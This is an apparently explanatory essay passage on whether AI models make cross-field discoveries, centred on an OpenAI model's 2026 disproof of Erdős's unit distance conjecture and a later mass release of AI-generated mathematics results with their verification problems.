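The harder problem is choosing which links to examine. Swanson counted 9,284 diseases and 32,726 substances in the index of a medical database, which makes about 304 million pairs. Spending one minute on each would take 578 years. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked candidates by how many intermediate terms they shared with a disease. It ranked magnesium 166th for migraine and fish oil 1,025th for Raynaud's.

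Having all the facts in one place is therefore not enough to bring the right two together. This is the central point of *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), a reply to Patel by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. He argues that people keep thinking in the background and learn from their own thoughts, whereas a language model has fixed weights and computes only when someone prompts it. He proposes a loop in which a program draws two stored concepts at random, a model looks for a connection, and a second model rates the result. Good ideas go back into the store. With n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so each added idea creates n new pairs to try. Nearly all of them would be worthless, and Gwern roughly estimates that daydreaming could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run.

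Others have suggested that models make no discoveries because they cannot do experiments. The blogger Sean Goedecke pointed out that this would not explain why they had made so little progress in mathematics, which needs no laboratory.

### How often one distance can occur

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat sheet. AI systems had already solved several of Erdős's easier problems, but this was one of the best-known questions in its field.

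A row of n points spaced 1 apart has n − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid has about 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points. Erdős got more pairs by counting a longer distance in the same grid. A point at distance 5 can be five steps away along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². This gives 12 neighbours instead of four. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns each distance of 5 into a distance of 1.

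The best distances are those whose squares have many prime factors that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4:

| Square of the distance | Prime factors | Neighbours of each point | Pairs, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4 | 2n |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 4n |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 | 8n |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 | 16n |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 | 32n |

Each new prime doubles the number of neighbours. But the primes keep getting larger, and the grid must be much wider than the distance or most of these neighbours fall outside it. Each doubling therefore needs a bigger increase in the number of points than the one before. The construction gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, and the exponent falls very slowly towards 1 as n grows.

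Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and he eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The model disproved it by constructing arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero that the proof did not calculate. Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that δ can be 0.014, in work that led to *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). With that value, each doubling of the points raises the average number of neighbours by about 1% (a factor of 2^0.014). According to ScienceAlert, this arrangement starts to beat the grid only at around 10^2,000,000 points.

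### What the model changed

The grid has a second description, in terms of numbers. Write the point a steps across and b steps up as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These are the Gaussian integers, and some ordinary primes can be factored in them. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The two factors are mirror images and have the same length, so dividing one by the other gives a number of length exactly 1:

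(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5

This is the step of three across and four up, divided by five. Each prime that factors in this way gives a choice between two mirror images, so each new prime doubles the number of neighbours.

The prime 5 splits into only one mirror-image pair in the Gaussian integers, so Erdős needed ever larger primes. Number theorists also study richer systems, called number fields, which contain further roots. The degree of a field is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its elements, and it is 2 for the field that contains the Gaussian integers. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single ordinary prime can split into f mirror-image pairs. The model instead kept its primes fixed and increased the degree of the field.

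Numbers from these fields become points on a sheet as follows:

1. Each number has f complex coordinates, so the numbers form a grid in a space of 2f dimensions.
2. Keep only the grid points whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of zero.
3. Keep one coordinate of each point. It gives a position on the flat sheet, and no two points land on the same spot.

Discarding coordinates usually changes distances. But in the fields the model used, a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them, so the useful steps still have length 1 on the sheet.

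The exponent stays above 1 because raising f multiplies both the number of points and the number of neighbours each point has. In a made-up example, raising f by one multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of neighbours per point by 2. Then n = 1,000^f, and each point has about 2^f, or n^0.1, neighbours. The number of pairs is therefore about n^1.1, however large n becomes.

Fields of higher degree could also spoil the result, because their grids may become too sparse or contain too few numbers of length 1. Golod and Shafarevich's 1964 theorem provides an infinite tower of fields in which both effects are limited. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) present a shorter version of the proof that nine mathematicians checked. They trace its main ingredients to that theorem and to later work by two groups of number theorists.

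### What a human solver would have needed

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, lists four conditions that a mathematician would have had to meet to find this construction:

- spend a lot of time on the problem;
- try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it;
- think it worthwhile to extend the grid to other number fields;
- know enough class field theory, the part of number theory that supplies the tower, to see that existing theorems would finish the argument.

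Only the last of the four conditions is mainly about knowing a second field. A narrow system could have the time and the willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, since neither requires breadth. Each condition reduces the number of candidates. If one mathematician in ten met each condition independently (an invented figure), only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

The experience of Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields, so he had the right tools and the right general approach, but he used fields of bounded degree. He had considered letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often does not work out.

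Sawin explains why it was hard to see that a sequence of fields would improve on Erdős's grid. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one richer field and take larger and larger numbers from it. Every choice of field gives the same bound Erdős found, so nothing suggests that a sequence would do better.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints come to k bits, someone without them could try all 2^k possibilities, so the difficulty is about 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to complete the proof with the right hints. Ten bits give 1,024 possibilities, and 40 give about a trillion. In this case the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to build on Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks they are fairly short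 in total. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distances would have needed many more. Even so, he would have recommended the new result to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

Daniel Litt, another of the nine, suggests that specialisation may keep some famous problems open, because the people working on them share a mistaken belief or do not know the field that contains the answer. He also observes that people choose a few questions and study them deeply, whereas the best autonomous results from AI have come from working through whole lists of problems. OpenAI found this proof by testing its model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

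The model's written reasoning fits these accounts. Arul Shankar, who read it, reports that the model was trying to build a counterexample in most of it and went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics. When the model reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically. It combined ideas in context and wrote out a great deal of its working, the condition under which models also combined facts best in laboratory tests.

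### Old ideas in a new combination

Bloom was less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own grid. A proof of the conjecture would probably have needed powerful new geometric tools, which the counterexample did not provide. Melissa Lee of Monash University, writing in ScienceAlert, says AI models excel at expertise and patient exploration, but their ability to make conceptual leaps is still unclear. Shankar disagrees, and takes the proof as evidence that models can have original and ingenious ideas. Alon and colleagues describe the growing degree as a novel ingredient, although researchers had already used infinite sequences of fields to design codes and pack spheres.

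Because the ingredients were old, we can name each one and show that it existed beforehand. This makes the model's success better evidence that one network can combine knowledge from different fields than if it had invented a new kind of geometry.

The case is weaker evidence that only a single model could have succeeded because it drew on published theorems, which separate systems could have passed to each other as text. The task also required more than chaining known steps. Someone had to swap what varied with what stayed fixed, and no existing theorem in either field indicated this step. The task therefore falls between the string functions that small models learned to chain and the polynomial problems they failed to solve.

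Specialists quickly took up the connection after the model made it. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), by Bloom, Sawin and two co-authors, appeared the same month and cites the companion paper, though it concerns a different problem. By July, other mathematicians followed with *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026). As with the inverse-square law, a few pages of text were enough to convey the idea.

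### Hundreds of results at once

A single success doesn't show how often a model fails. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger set of results from another internal model, which it did not name. Some reports give the size of the release as 722 and others as 372, because the 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Most of the other figures come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

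| Measure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | About 4,000 | |
| Families of results | 372 | 9% of problems |
| Claimed full solutions | About 234 | 63% of families |
| Claimed solutions of special cases | About 100 | 27% of families |
| Results with a complete machine-checkable proof | About 156 | 42% of families |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% of families |

The claimed success rate is about 6% if only full solutions count. Neither percentage is a clean measure, because OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough, and a rate depends on how hard the chosen problems are. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each failed attempt took as much computing, the model used the equivalent of about 32 hours for each family that OpenAI published.

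The machine-checkable proofs are in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Lean shows that a proof establishes the statement as coded, but a person still has to check that the coded statement matches the original problem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this check. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports an OpenAI representative's estimate that about half the results had appeared without full verification.

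OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them and that the same error affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The three withdrawals don't establish an error rate, because they include only mistakes that were found almost immediately.

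At least one major result has held up under later checks. The release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers, do not exist. Number theorists had tried for decades to rule them out. By 5 November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians had posted a series of ever simpler proofs, including one of three pages. Ben Green of Oxford obtained his version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model. Finding a shorter proof is a demanding check because it requires understanding why the argument works.

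In May, Gowers was relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample, which a computer might find by trying many things. But 79% of the results in the October release were not counterexamples, so a talent for constructing examples cannot explain most of them. This does not refute his account, because a short search can still lead an expert to a proof that covers every case.

### Counting proofs that cross fields

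Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 372 results needed ideas from more than one field. Two of the best-known results show why a count would be difficult. One shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues report that its contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. The result therefore combines methods, but both belong to number theory.

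The other concerns equations such as y² = x³ − 2. The model produced a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of this general type, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof combines number theory with the theory of computation, but the question itself involves both fields, and the people who work on it already know both. The proof also relies on two other results in the release that nobody had confirmed.

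A more useful count would include only proofs that use a field specialists in the problem do not normally use. Lean could help, because a formal proof records every earlier theorem it depends on, and an investigator could sort those theorems by branch of mathematics. The papers' references are less reliable. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine who examined the May proof, found that it did not cite closely related earlier work.

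The investigator would also need to compare the count with how often human proofs cross fields on problems of similar difficulty. If the model's proofs crossed fields no more often, its success would probably be due more to prolonged search than to breadth of knowledge.

### Whether specialists could have done the same

OpenAI says that the model behind the May result was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics and not aimed at this problem. The model may still have had extensive mathematical training, and OpenAI has not shown that its knowledge of other subjects helped. Discrete geometry and algebraic number theory are both branches of mathematics, so a model trained only on mathematics could have known both. Specialised systems had also come close to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The unit distance result is evidence that a model can combine distant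 parts of mathematics, but the proof does not draw on any field far from mathematics.

Two specialist systems that exchange text are harder to dismiss as an alternative to a single model. One could specialize in discrete geometry and the other in algebraic number theory. At the key step, the geometry system would have to send the question of whether there are fields of ever higher degree in which a fixed prime keeps splitting while the grids do not become too sparse. The number theory system could return a yes and the name of the theorem. Both messages fit in a few lines, so very little would be lost by communicating in text.

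A narrow geometry model could not formulate the question for a number theory model without using a good deal of number theory itself. It would have to treat the grid as a set of numbers, consider whether other number systems might do better, and work out which properties they need. The number theory model could start from its own field, but would need a reason to consider points on a plane.

Wood thinks human experts of the kind who examined the model's proof would have found a counterexample if they had met a month earlier to look for one and had worked for as long as they later spent studying the proof. But without the proof, nobody had a reason to assemble them. On this view, the group had the necessary skills but lacked somebody to choose the problem, the experts and the direction. With a single model, nobody has to assemble experts, because all its knowledge is available whenever it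 works on a problem. However, Wood's claim is about people with broad mathematical training, and she made it after seeing the answer.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train four models of equal size on text from before May 2026. One would learn from all of it, another from mathematics alone, a third from mathematics without discrete geometry, and a fourth from mathematics without algebraic number theory. The last two would work as a pair by exchanging text. The general model, the mathematics-only model and the pair would each attempt the same few hundred open problems with the same total computing. If the mathematics-only model matched the general one, knowledge outside mathematics would have contributed nothing. If the pair matched it too, a single network would not have needed to learn both fields. Removing a field from the training text would be difficult,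 because its ideas appear in so many other fields.

Without such a comparison, a case report can show that a general model did something, but not that its generality was the cause. OpenAI studied how success on the unit distance problem changed with the amount of computation, which gives evidence about persistence but little about breadth. Outsiders also cannot check which tasks the model was trained on. For the October release, they have summaries of its reasoning for only ten families of results.

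### Outside mathematics

Evidence from other sciences is thinner. The Virtual Lab's nanobody designs drew on several fields, but people had set the goal. An immunologist has credited OpenAI's o1-pro with a new idea for treating cancer, though he had first described the problem and his approach to it. In such cases it is hard to tell how much the human's input had already suggested the connection between fields.

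Gwern's loop would need a dependable critic in any field, and mathematics has one. A computer can reject a faulty proof in Lean, and an expert can often find the error in a written one. Confirming a link between a substance and a disease may take years of clinical trials, and the 1973 report on magnesium had only ten patients. If a model proposed the thousand most plausible treatments for a disease, doctors would still have to decide which to test. Fish oil would not have been among the top thousand in the automatic ranking for Raynaud's syndrome.
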